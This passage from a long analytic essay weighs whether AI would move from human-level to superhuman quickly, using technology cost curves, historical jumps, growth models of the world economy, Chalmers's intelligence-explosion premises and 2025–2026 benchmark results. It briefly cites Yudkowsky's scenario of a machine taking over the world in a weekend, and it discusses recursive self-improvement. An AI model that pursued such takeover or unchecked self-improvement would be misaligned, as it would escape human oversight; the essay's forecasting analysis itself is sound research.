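where d is the number of parts that each change affects and γ is the difficulty of improving a single part. With γ = 1, doubling the number of attempts halves the cost if d = 1, but cuts it by only about 21 per cent if d = 3. The total number of parts does not affect this long-run rate. A technology with a thousand separate parts can improve faster than one with ten that all depend on one another.

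In most real designs, some parts have many links and others few. The easy parts soon become cheap, and the part that is hardest to improve then accounts for most of the remaining cost and determines how fast the whole technology improves. When a single part dominates in this way, the simulated cost falls in large drops separated by long waits. Progress can therefore come in bursts even when the technology is far from any limit.

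McNerney and colleagues suggested testing the model against engineers' charts of which parts affect which, but did not do so. They also warned that γ is hard to measure independently. The model therefore offers a plausible explanation for the differences but does not show that complexity caused them. The patent data suggest another possible explanation, which is that technologies with central patents may improve quickly because they can draw more on advances elsewhere.

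### How often progress jumps

Averages can hide sudden leaps, which matter because a hard takeoff would be a very large one. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for leaps in 38 historical trends. It searched for inventions that seemed likely to have caused one, chose a measure for each, and estimated how many years ahead of trend the new level arrived.

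Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, the gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the invention arrived 95 years ahead of the earlier trend.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of more than a century. In 12 of those 15, a jump of more than a century also stood out clearly from a well-established trend. Nuclear weapons advanced the energy released per unit weight of explosive by about 7,000 years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, advanced the speed of messages across the ocean by 2,085 years.

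These counts overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain them. AI Impacts treats its result as a loose upper bound. The size of a jump also depends on the curve used to extrapolate past progress. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven jumps of more than ten years' progress if the past trend is modeled as linear or exponential, but none if it is modeled as a suitable hyperbola.

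Even the real leaps were often narrow. The telegraph sped up messages but not passengers, whose next jump of more than a century's progress came with the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919. Nuclear weapons were not clearly more cost-effective than other explosives. Some jumps were followed by a lasting change of pace, which is closer to what More means by a surge. For example, around the time of a breakthrough in superconducting materials in 1987, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts went from rising 0.4 degrees a year to rising 5.7 degrees a year.

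Two of the cases concern AI. The ratings of the best chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition showed none either when AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep learning boom, won a leading competition in 2012, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results for comparison. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be an exception. It puts the default chance of a large jump in any particular technology quite low, and finds the arguments for treating AGI differently unconvincing, but not decisively so.

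### When technologies rise together

Technologies sometimes rise in groups. The economist Carlota Perez, in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), divides industrial history since 1771 into five "great surges of development", each lasting about half a century. They begin with mechanised cotton spinning, steam railways, cheap steel, the mass-produced car and the microprocessor. In each surge, a cluster of related industries grows around a few cheap inputs and then spreads through the rest of the economy, usually with a financial crash partway through. Perez's surges affect a whole economy, whereas More's 2012 definition concerns a single technology.

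Economists call the kind of invention that can start such a wave a general-purpose technology. It spreads to many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* gives lasers, integrated circuits, computers and the internet as recent examples. Integrated circuits improved rapidly for decades, and researchers usually credit them for the improvement in computers.

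In a 2002 report sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce, Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were converging. They expected tools from each field to become increasingly useful in the others as researchers in all four learned to work with matter and information at the smallest scales.

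Technologies that rise together may share a cause, a starting date or a rate of improvement, but sharing one does not guarantee sharing the others. Computers help improve both engines and engine software, yet Singh and colleagues estimate that one improves more than twelve times as fast as the other. Nuclear power and solar cells both entered practical use in the late 1950s. By 2013, according to Farmer and Lafond, solar modules had become about 2,330 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity in the United States had become two or three times more expensive.

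Perez's history is mainly evidence that technologies share causes and starting dates. Her surges are also easier to recognise in hindsight, when the historian knows which inventions mattered. The convergence thesis comes closer to predicting a common rate, but the record gives it little support. The cost of DNA sequencing fell even faster than that of transistors, while Singh and colleagues estimate that the wider group of enzyme-based methods for making, detecting and copying biological molecules improves by less than 6 per cent a year. These figures are not strictly comparable, because one measures cost and the other comes from patents. Even so, very fast progress in reading DNA evidently did not make the rest of biotechnology improve as quickly.

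People may also see a common acceleration because of which trends they pay attention to. Alexander Chislenko, who also commented on Vinge's idea in 1998, wrote that "we pay most attention to the parameters that are just about to peak". He said futurists had watched population until its growth slowed, then energy use, then the expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. Each time, all of history seemed to have been leading up to the explosive growth of that one quantity, and people forgot that they had recently felt the same about another.

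Chislenko thought people might soon lose interest in computing too. They haven't, so his pattern is a poor guide to when a particular trend will end. But it is still a good reason to doubt claims that the fastest trend of the day represents the pace of technology in general.

### If machines do the research

People did the research behind all these records. Automated research could change the rates, and the data leave room for very different guesses about how much. If total production grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law becomes

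cost = b × e^(−wgt),

which is Moore's law with m = wg. Nagy and colleagues found that production had in fact grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which is why the two laws forecast about equally well. But they imply different things about a sudden increase in effort. If progress depends on the calendar, more effort changes nothing. If it depends on accumulated experience, costs fall as quickly as people or machines can gain that experience.

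The Second World War offers a partial test of whether extra effort speeds up improvement, because governments suddenly ordered far more military equipment. Lafond and others, cited by Singh and colleagues, found that growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs, so the extra effort accounted for only about half of it. Wartime production is also an imperfect stand-in for research. Singh and colleagues found almost no relationship between the number of patents in a technology and its rate of improvement, which suggests that a large research effort alone does not make a technology improve quickly.

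In McNerney's model, AI could make progress more uneven across technologies even if it increased effort in every technology at once. If machines multiplied the total number of attempts in each technology by a thousand, with γ = 1, a technology whose parts can change separately would become about a thousand times cheaper. A technology in which three parts must change together would become ten times cheaper, and one in which ten must change together would become only twice as cheap.

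However, the inventors in this model choose new designs at random. McNerney and colleagues acknowledged that an intelligent designer should do better, and an AI might do much better. It could test the most promising combinations first, or redesign a product so that its parts no longer depend on one another. Such redesigns would most help the technologies with the most interdependent parts, and could narrow the gaps between technologies' rates of improvement. Past rates therefore don't limit what automated research could achieve, but anyone who expects all technologies to improve at one pace needs to explain why the old differences would disappear.

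AI is software that runs on chips, and both software and chips are near the fast end of the range of improvement rates. Slow progress in drugs or engines is not by itself a reason to expect a long interval between human-level and superhuman AI. It would be a reason only if AI research came to depend on something that improves just as slowly, such as the supply of electricity.

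## Whether world economic growth came in separate jumps

Individual technologies improve at very different rates, but their combined effect shows up in the output of the world economy, which has grown faster and faster over thousands of years. Some economists think the growth rate jumped to a much higher level two or three times and stayed roughly constant in between. Others think growth has followed a single accelerating curve since the invention of farming or even earlier. People who expect surges can cite the first view as a precedent, and people who expect a runaway can cite the second.

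### Hanson's three modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted separate jumps to estimates of world output by the economic historian Brad De Long. For most of history nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so De Long could estimate output from population. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, which gave him 54 data points from two million BC to AD 2000. He found that three growth modes, each with a constant doubling time, together reproduced the series with an average error of 1.7 per cent.

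| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed compared with the mode before | Growth in output due to the mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 150 times | 480-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 250 times | 190-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 140 times | at least 590-fold |

No economy came before hunting, so Hanson compared hunting-era growth with the growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size about every 34 million years.

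He joined the modes with a formula in which x is the output of the old mode, y is that of the new one, and a is a number fitted to the data:

total output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

If a is 1, the two outputs add up. If a is very large, the total equals the larger of the two, so growth changes abruptly when the new mode overtakes the old one. If a is between 0 and 1, the modes boost each other and the change takes much longer. For the arrival of farming, Hanson estimated a at 2.4. That implies a sharp transition, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land. For industry he estimated 0.094, which fits the fact that better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology often improved farming. This slow transition is why industry becomes dominant in the table only in 2020.

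Hanson's forecast assumes that the next jump will resemble earlier ones. If the next mode outpaces industry by one of the three ratios in the table, world output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his illustration, the new mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did between two million BC and 2040.

The date of the next jump is much less certain than its size. If the industrial mode had ended after multiplying output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of estimating the date gave results between 2067 and 2120.

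In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. His caution is justified, because three modes provide only two transitions, and the third ratio compares economic output with the size of animal brains. Hanson also tried a simple sum of four modes, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent. In that model the ratios differ so much that the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. The narrow range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore depends on which of the two models is chosen. His other estimates have varied too. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), an email he sent about three months before the paper's first version, gives a range of one month to four years, and his later blog post *The Great Cycle Rule* suggests about a month.

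### One accelerating curve

The economist Michael Kremer gave the other reading its best-known form in 1993, using estimates of world population since one million BC. His explanation is a loop:

1. A larger population has more ideas, and one person's use of an idea does not stop anyone else from using it.
2. Better technology raises output.
3. While people live near subsistence, extra output lets the population grow.
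4. The larger population has ideas even faster.

In the simplest version, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, and Kremer's estimates came close to this.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a similar loop to world output since 10,000 BC. Stated informally, his equation is

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shock,

where Y is world output, s is a constant, B measures how strongly size speeds up growth, and δ covers steady losses such as wear and forgotten skills. Without the last two terms, this is the equation used earlier for machine intelligence, with p equal to 1 + B. Any B above 0 makes growth hyperbolic. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so each time output doubles, its growth rate rises by about 46 per cent and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long.

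Roodman illustrates how the loop speeds up in a plain-language account for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy now has four times as much to invest, so in the next generation each input grows from 2 units to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. If technology stood still, output would only double in each generation.

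The random shocks have lasting effects. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so it can delay the explosion in output. Roodman simulated many alternative histories starting in 10,000 BC. In one, output exploded by 3000 BC, and in others it had still not done so by AD 5000. The median date of the explosion was AD 1527.

When he started the simulations from actual output in 2019, the median date of the explosion was 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that output would never explode was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. He had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible without making it inevitable. Randomness varied the date considerably, but an explosion remained almost certain.

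Roodman reads the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, his simulated output soared and then fell to zero. He also argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Standard models produce steady growth because economists assume that technology or population grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. Once every input depends on output, steady growth almost never occurs. Yet output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, and Roodman knows of no equally simple theory that explains this.

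His own test also found a weakness in the single curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated later output. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. When he repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time with all the earlier data, actual output was again above the 90th percentile. The industrial revolution was therefore too abrupt to be easily explained as a random fluctuation around a smooth curve, which is some evidence for Hanson's reading.

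### Garfinkel's objection

Most of the numbers behind both readings are guesses. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BC is an estimated four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. All three economists relied on population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." One of the newer figures that Hanson substituted, half a million people in about 750,000 BC, may be a mistake, because Roodman found that the area and population density in the figure's source multiply to nearly ten million.

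In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argues that such data can't show whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. He traced Kremer's estimates for the period between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. When he fitted the curve only to population data up to 1700, the range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes both zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth, and roughly the value that Roodman found for population, so the test rules out very little. Garfinkel also looked at population estimates from radiocarbon dating. He thought they fitted bursts of growth around the start of intensive farming slightly better than steady acceleration, but he wasn't sure that they were reliable.

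Garfinkel finds it at least as plausible that the industrial revolution was a one-off change. Farming societies depended on plants and animals for energy, had little organised research and lacked many modern financial and legal institutions. He doubts that an equation based mainly on population can capture all these differences.

In the comments under Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, and gave an example. If the population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have increased it 13,000-fold. That is far too much, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for AD 1 is wrong and the population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is believable without any acceleration.

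Christiano still preferred the single curve because it is simpler. Hanson's models fit the data much better than the best simple hyperbola, which had an average error of 10 per cent, but they have eight adjustable numbers, compared with two or three for the hyperbola. Christiano also pointed out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same pattern. The evidence on this point does not clearly favor either reading, because both predict rapid acceleration in the one period with usable data.

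Roodman replied that much of Garfinkel's case was against B = 1, Kremer's value, but that any B above 0 leads to an explosion. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. Roodman allowed that growth may well accelerate in episodes, but he didn't think this made an explosion much less likely. If each of Hanson's modes is over a hundred times faster than the last, the one after next could arrive within days and double output in seconds. Roodman also objected that Hanson's formula, taken literally, implies that every later mode was already growing unnoticed two million years ago. Hanson had suggested that a new mode might become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size, but his formula doesn't include such a threshold.

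The dispute affects the forecast less than its length suggests. Garfinkel thinks even someone who accepts separate jumps should put the chance of at least one more above 50 per cent, though lower than the single curve implies. *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, similarly concludes that explosive growth this century would remain a serious possibility under Hanson's reading, but acknowledges that there is no strong reason to expect the next mode to follow the pattern of earlier ones.

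### The slowdown since 1960

For more than half a century, growth has been slower than the single curve predicts. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbola that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Output growth has slowed less, but in Roodman's tests output has fallen further below the predicted path since 1960. The world economy doubled in about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

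Hanson's model also fits the slowdown poorly. He put the midpoint of the transition to industry at 2020, when his formula gives a growth rate midway between those of farming and industry, with the economy doubling about every 12 and a half years. Growth should have been speeding up towards that rate. A later midpoint would explain part of the gap between predicted and actual growth, and Hanson got 2060 when he fitted the model using only data up to 1900. He concluded from this test that his dates were less reliable than his growth rates.

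A one-off industrial revolution followed by steady growth fits the last few decades more easily. Roodman thinks the slowdown could be permanent or a pause of a century or so, since earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. In More's terms, the slowdown could be the tail of a surge.

Christiano expects acceleration to resume eventually, but the recent slowdown makes him think stagnation is more likely than he otherwise would. He measures time in doublings of output because he thinks the wait for the next acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. By this measure, the 19 years from 2000 to 2019 count as much as nine centuries of farming, so the recent slowdown is stronger evidence against continuous acceleration than a much longer flat stretch in ancient times would be. AI Impacts reports that he also uses doublings to define a slow takeoff, in which output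 doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

### From world output to the interval

Hanson agrees with More that there can be several jumps, but he also thinks a jump can speed up the whole economy, as in the single-takeoff model. In Christiano's account of how AI might do this, an automated sector that doubles every year or two adds about five percentage points to world growth once it makes up a tenth of the economy, and about ten points one or two years later. But world output is a total, and it could double every few weeks even if some technologies barely improved. Faster growth in the whole economy would therefore not resolve More's objection about a common pace.

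Hanson's modes also differ from surges, because a mode keeps growing at its own rate until a faster one overtakes it. Garfinkel mentions another account of history, in which growth slows within each era until a breakthrough starts the next. That account is closer to More's view.

Neither reading gives the interval between human-level and superhuman AI, because world output does not directly measure machine intelligence. To estimate the interval from growth history, we would have to assume that it takes a fixed number of doublings of world output. If it took five, an arbitrary figure, the interval would be 95 years at the pace of 2000 to 2019, and ten weeks in a mode that doubles output every two weeks.

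We would also have to assume that human-level AI is enough to start the new growth mode. This is reasonable, since Hanson cites forecasts that computers will start one by substituting for most human labour. But if only superhuman AI could start it, growth would stay at the old, slow pace for the whole interval between human-level and superhuman AI.

The first assumption is the weaker one, because a technology can advance much faster than the economy. Hanson noted that computer hardware had been doubling every year or two, while world output took about fifteen years to double. If AI research can also outpace the economy, AI could go from human-level to superhuman before world growth changed noticeably.

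## What counts as human-level, superhuman and the interval between them

The growth curves described earlier ran from a human level of 1 to a superhuman level of 100, both arbitrary choices. Raising the endpoint from 100 to 1,000 lengthens the interval on the exponential curve from 9.2 years to 13.8, but adds only about three months on the hyperbolic curve. The definition of superhuman therefore matters much more to people who expect steadier growth than to people who expect a runaway. The starting point matters to both groups, and moving it from 1 to 2 shortens the hyperbolic interval by about a third.

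### Chalmers's three levels

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument for an intelligence explosion as a series of premises, so that critics would have to say which one they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, began by defining three levels:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

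He stipulated that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence. A weakly superhuman mind in Vinge's sense could therefore still be only AI, and AI++ is the closest match to strong superhumanity. His premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a disaster or a deliberate ban, stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. "Before long" means within centuries. "Soon after" means within decades, although Chalmers thought "within years" would not be unreasonable.

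The interval from AI to AI++ includes two of these steps, so it could last several decades without contradicting Chalmers. More could therefore accept all three premises and still expect a surge. Hanson criticized this looseness in Overcoming Bias' *When Is "Soon"?*, contrasting it with Yudkowsky's scenario of a machine in a basement that becomes powerful enough to take over the world in a weekend. Hanson also argued that rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied in *The Singularity: A Reply* that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, and that 90 points in 300 years would reach AI+ at best.

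Chalmers argued for the first premise on the grounds that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain, and that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. The second premise depends on how they build the AI. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm, so an AI built that way should soon lead to a better one. Simulating a brain doesn't lead to a better AI in the same way, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

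The third premise breaks Good's argument into steps. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its designers by some margin, it designs a machine that is better by at least the same margin, and so on until one of the machines is AI++. This requires that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis. He acknowledged that it might fail. If the first generation gains 10 per cent and each later gain is half the one before, intelligence never gets more than about 21 per cent above where it started.

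The length of the interval depends heavily on how fast the machines think. Chalmers supposes that each machine needs two years of its own thinking time to produce a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent and twice as fast. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, another of his illustrative figures, reaching it takes 49 generations. That would take 98 years at a constant speed. With the doublings, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and all 49 fit into four years. The total is still about four years if the doublings stop once the machines are a thousand times faster. The four-year figure assumes that experiments and manufacturing speed up along with thinking. In 1998 More granted that engineers could speed up a human-level mind, so his objection would be to the 10 per cent gain in intelligence.

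### Other places to start and stop

The philosopher Nick Bostrom placed the end of the interval much further away. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, but the takeoff he described continues past that point. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), a machine first reaches rough parity with a human, then matches the combined intellectual ability of humanity, and finally attains "strong superintelligence", which is vastly greater still.

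Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Vinge's soft takeoff, which takes years, would be moderate on this scale, and so could Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years. Two people who disagree about whether takeoff will be slow may therefore expect it to take the same number of years.

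Surveys of AI researchers usually measure the interval from "high-level machine intelligence", which they define differently. Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in a survey published in 2016, meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In the larger surveys that Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led since 2016, the term means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines meet Grace's definition only when they outperform people even at the tasks they do worst, and by then they may be far better than people at other tasks. Under her definition, the interval therefore starts later and is shorter, even if the machines improve at the same rate.

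More recent definitions use a profile of abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require a machine to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They give equal weight to ten areas from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, mathematics, vision and several kinds of memory, and count a score of 100 per cent as AGI. They define superintelligence separately, in almost the same words as Bostrom.

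*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing machines with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It describes a machine that beats the median person in all ten of the paper's cognitive faculties, and one that reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. Both are within the human range. The top level of an earlier DeepMind scale, "superhuman", means outperforming 100 per cent of humans, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). A machine that did so by a small margin would be AI+ but far from AI++.

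### Why there may be no single crossing date

Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 per cent. Extending a line through these two scores would not give a reliable date for 100 per cent, because not every ability improved. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so that part of the score had no upward trend to extend.

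*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets exceptional strength in one area hide a complete lack of ability in another. If the weakest area determined the score, GPT-5 would get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a machine scoring 90 per cent overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

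One way to keep a single date for human-level AI is to wait until the last ability reaches that level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that "all tasks at human expert level" remains a coherent standard however uneven a machine's abilities are. But it is hard to tell how close a machine is to meeting it. A machine that beats people in 80 per cent of areas may be almost there or very far away, depending on what is in the other 20 per cent.

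Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that general intelligence can be measured as a single quantity. They think it is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that any way of weighting these into one number would be arbitrary. Different but equally reasonable weights would give a different score, and so a different date. They expect machines to combine superhuman abilities with surprising failures, and agree with the philosopher Susan Schneider that a machine could become superintelligent without ever having had a human pattern of abilities.

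I think this is a good argument against a precise crossing date, but a weaker one against the idea of a finish. A machine that greatly exceeded people at nearly everything would come out ahead under every reasonable set of weights.

### How long machines took to cross the human range

The dates are easier to find for single tasks. AI Impacts and its researchers have estimated how long machines took to go from a low human level to a high one. The last row of the table gives a narrower comparison for Go.

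| Task | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | 49 years |
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best player in the world, 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert or slightly better, 2016 | 20 years |
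| Image recognition | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 years |
| Go, professionals only | Beat a professional, October 2015 | Beat Lee Sedol, a leading champion, March 2016 | 5 months |

Go appears twice because the choice of starting level changes the interval from decades to months. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, started with beginners, although the evidence for early programs is largely informed guesses. Often nobody has measured the lower level, and *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers test some programs only against experts.

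The length of the interval also depends on which event marks its end. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) ends it in 2006, when a program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating. Ending it with Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov would make it nine years shorter. In StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, the result depends on whether the machine may give commands faster than a person can. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, ends the interval at a professional level, since beating one strong player did not show that the program was better than all human players.

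Some other entries are doubtful. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* warns that its data are somewhat unreliable. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* gives a crossing time of about ten years, but the dates on the same page are twenty years apart. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), the short crossing time is based on five informal testers at the lower end of the human range and one practised annotator at the upper end. Few people train seriously at that task, so nobody knows how good the best could become.

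Chess has the longest numerical record. Programs gained an average of 43 rating points a year while crossing the human range, and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. If these figures are right, the rate of improvement changed little around the human level. However, the early ratings have no clear source. Chess programs also do not design their successors, so Good's argument gives no reason to expect faster progress once they reach that level.

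These records count against Yudkowsky's idea that machines will pass through the human range quickly because it is narrow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* finds that the range looks wide in practice. In one mathematics competition, for example, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. The near-identical design of human brains seems to support Yudkowsky, but breaking a random part can make a machine much worse even if the machine was hard to build and would be hard to improve.

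Most of the well-documented cases are board games, and people improved the programs. AI Impacts accepts that machines that improve themselves might cross the range much faster. The studies also correspond only to Chalmers's step from AI to AI+, one task at a time, and do not measure the step from AI+ to AI++.

### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Recent systems have improved much faster on some tests. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5 per cent when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent 14 months later.

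The two scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) is a corrected set of 43 problems, down from 50, published as part of an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Even if the same share of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score on the rest would have been below 10 per cent, so the corrections cannot explain most of the rise. But the 14 months is not comparable with the 49 years for chess, because these problems are far beyond the average adult and test the top of the human range in one subject.

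ARC-AGI-3 tests something people find easy, which is working out the rules and goal of small interactive games that come without instructions. People can solve every game. The best AI system scored 0.5 per cent when the test was released (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, March 2026). The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. This is the score to compare with those of other models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

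Whether Astra had reached the human standard therefore depended on the harness. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a whole system, including its tools, because that is what people use. They accept an awkward result: a model seems more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, much as a person might seem more intelligent with a calculator.

Reliability on long tasks has lagged behind these scores. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The result is impressive, but completing half of one's tasks is a low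 standard for a human professional. If the risk of a mistake that makes the task fail were the same in every hour of work, a model with a horizon of exactly 16 hours would complete 80 per cent of five-hour tasks and 18 per cent of 40-hour tasks. It would reach 99 per cent only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

People often do better than a constant risk of failure implies. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) attributes this to learning during the task, sudden insight, and noticing and correcting problems, which current models do poorly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

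### One table, several intervals

Suppose AI reaches human and superhuman levels in five abilities on the following invented dates.

| Ability | Human level | Superhuman level | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Year 0 | Year 5 | 5 years |
| Programming | Year 1 | Year 3 | 2 years |
| AI research | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
| Learning from experience | Year 7 | Year 10 | 3 years |
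| Running long projects | Year 9 | Year 15 | 6 years |

The interval is three years if measured from the first human-level ability to the first superhuman one (year 0 to year 3), six years from the last human-level ability to the last superhuman one (year 9 to year 15), and 15 years from the first human-level ability to the last superhuman one. It is two years (year 4 to year 6) if "human-level" and "superhuman" each require only a majority of the abilities. Programming becomes superhuman six years before AI can run a long project as well as a person, so during those years AI is superhuman at some abilities and subhuman at others.

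A surge advocate would see five separate rises that begin and end at different times, with no single year in which everything changed. A single-takeoff advocate would point out that most abilities become superhuman within three years of reaching human level, and that AI research is one of the fastest. The single-takeoff advocate would then question the last two rows, asking why learning from experience would still take until year 10, and long projects until year 15, if superhuman AI researchers had been working on both since year 6.

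### If only AI research matters

This reply has a basis in Chalmers's paper, where he restates his argument for readers who doubt that general intelligence exists. The restated version uses a single self-amplifying capacity, such as programming. Machines that are better at it can build machines that are better still. Other abilities improve too, as long as large enough gains in the first capacity can always produce gains in them.

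If AI research is such a capacity, the dates after year 6 should come earlier. Suppose superhuman AI researchers speed up all remaining progress fivefold. AI then reaches human level at running long projects in year 6.6 and superhuman level in year 7.8. The last-to-last interval shrinks from six years to 1.2, and the first-to-last interval from 15 years to 7.8. If the researchers can speed up progress on every ability except running long projects, neither interval changes.

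The relevant starting date would also change. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI" as AI that can carry out all AI research and development without human input, and list it among the types that may arrive before or after AGI. Such an AI might still be poor at music or at recognising faces. A low score for general ability would then be weak evidence that a takeoff was far away, and the most informative tests would measure the ability to do AI research.

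However, AI research may not be a single ability. It involves programming and mathematics, but also learning from failed experiments and keeping a project on course for months. If AI research requires running long projects as well as people do, the date in the third row is wrong, because no machine in this example can do the whole job before year 9.

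## Whether human-level AI would quickly build superhuman AI

An AI that could do every part of AI research as well as today's researchers would be human-level in the sense that matters most for a runaway. The argument that it would soon lead to strongly superhuman AI has four premises:

1. Human-level AI can do AI research.
2. People can copy it and speed it up, so much more research gets done.
3. More research produces better AI, which does more research still.
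4. The improvements do not run out, or become too hard to find, before AI is strongly superhuman.

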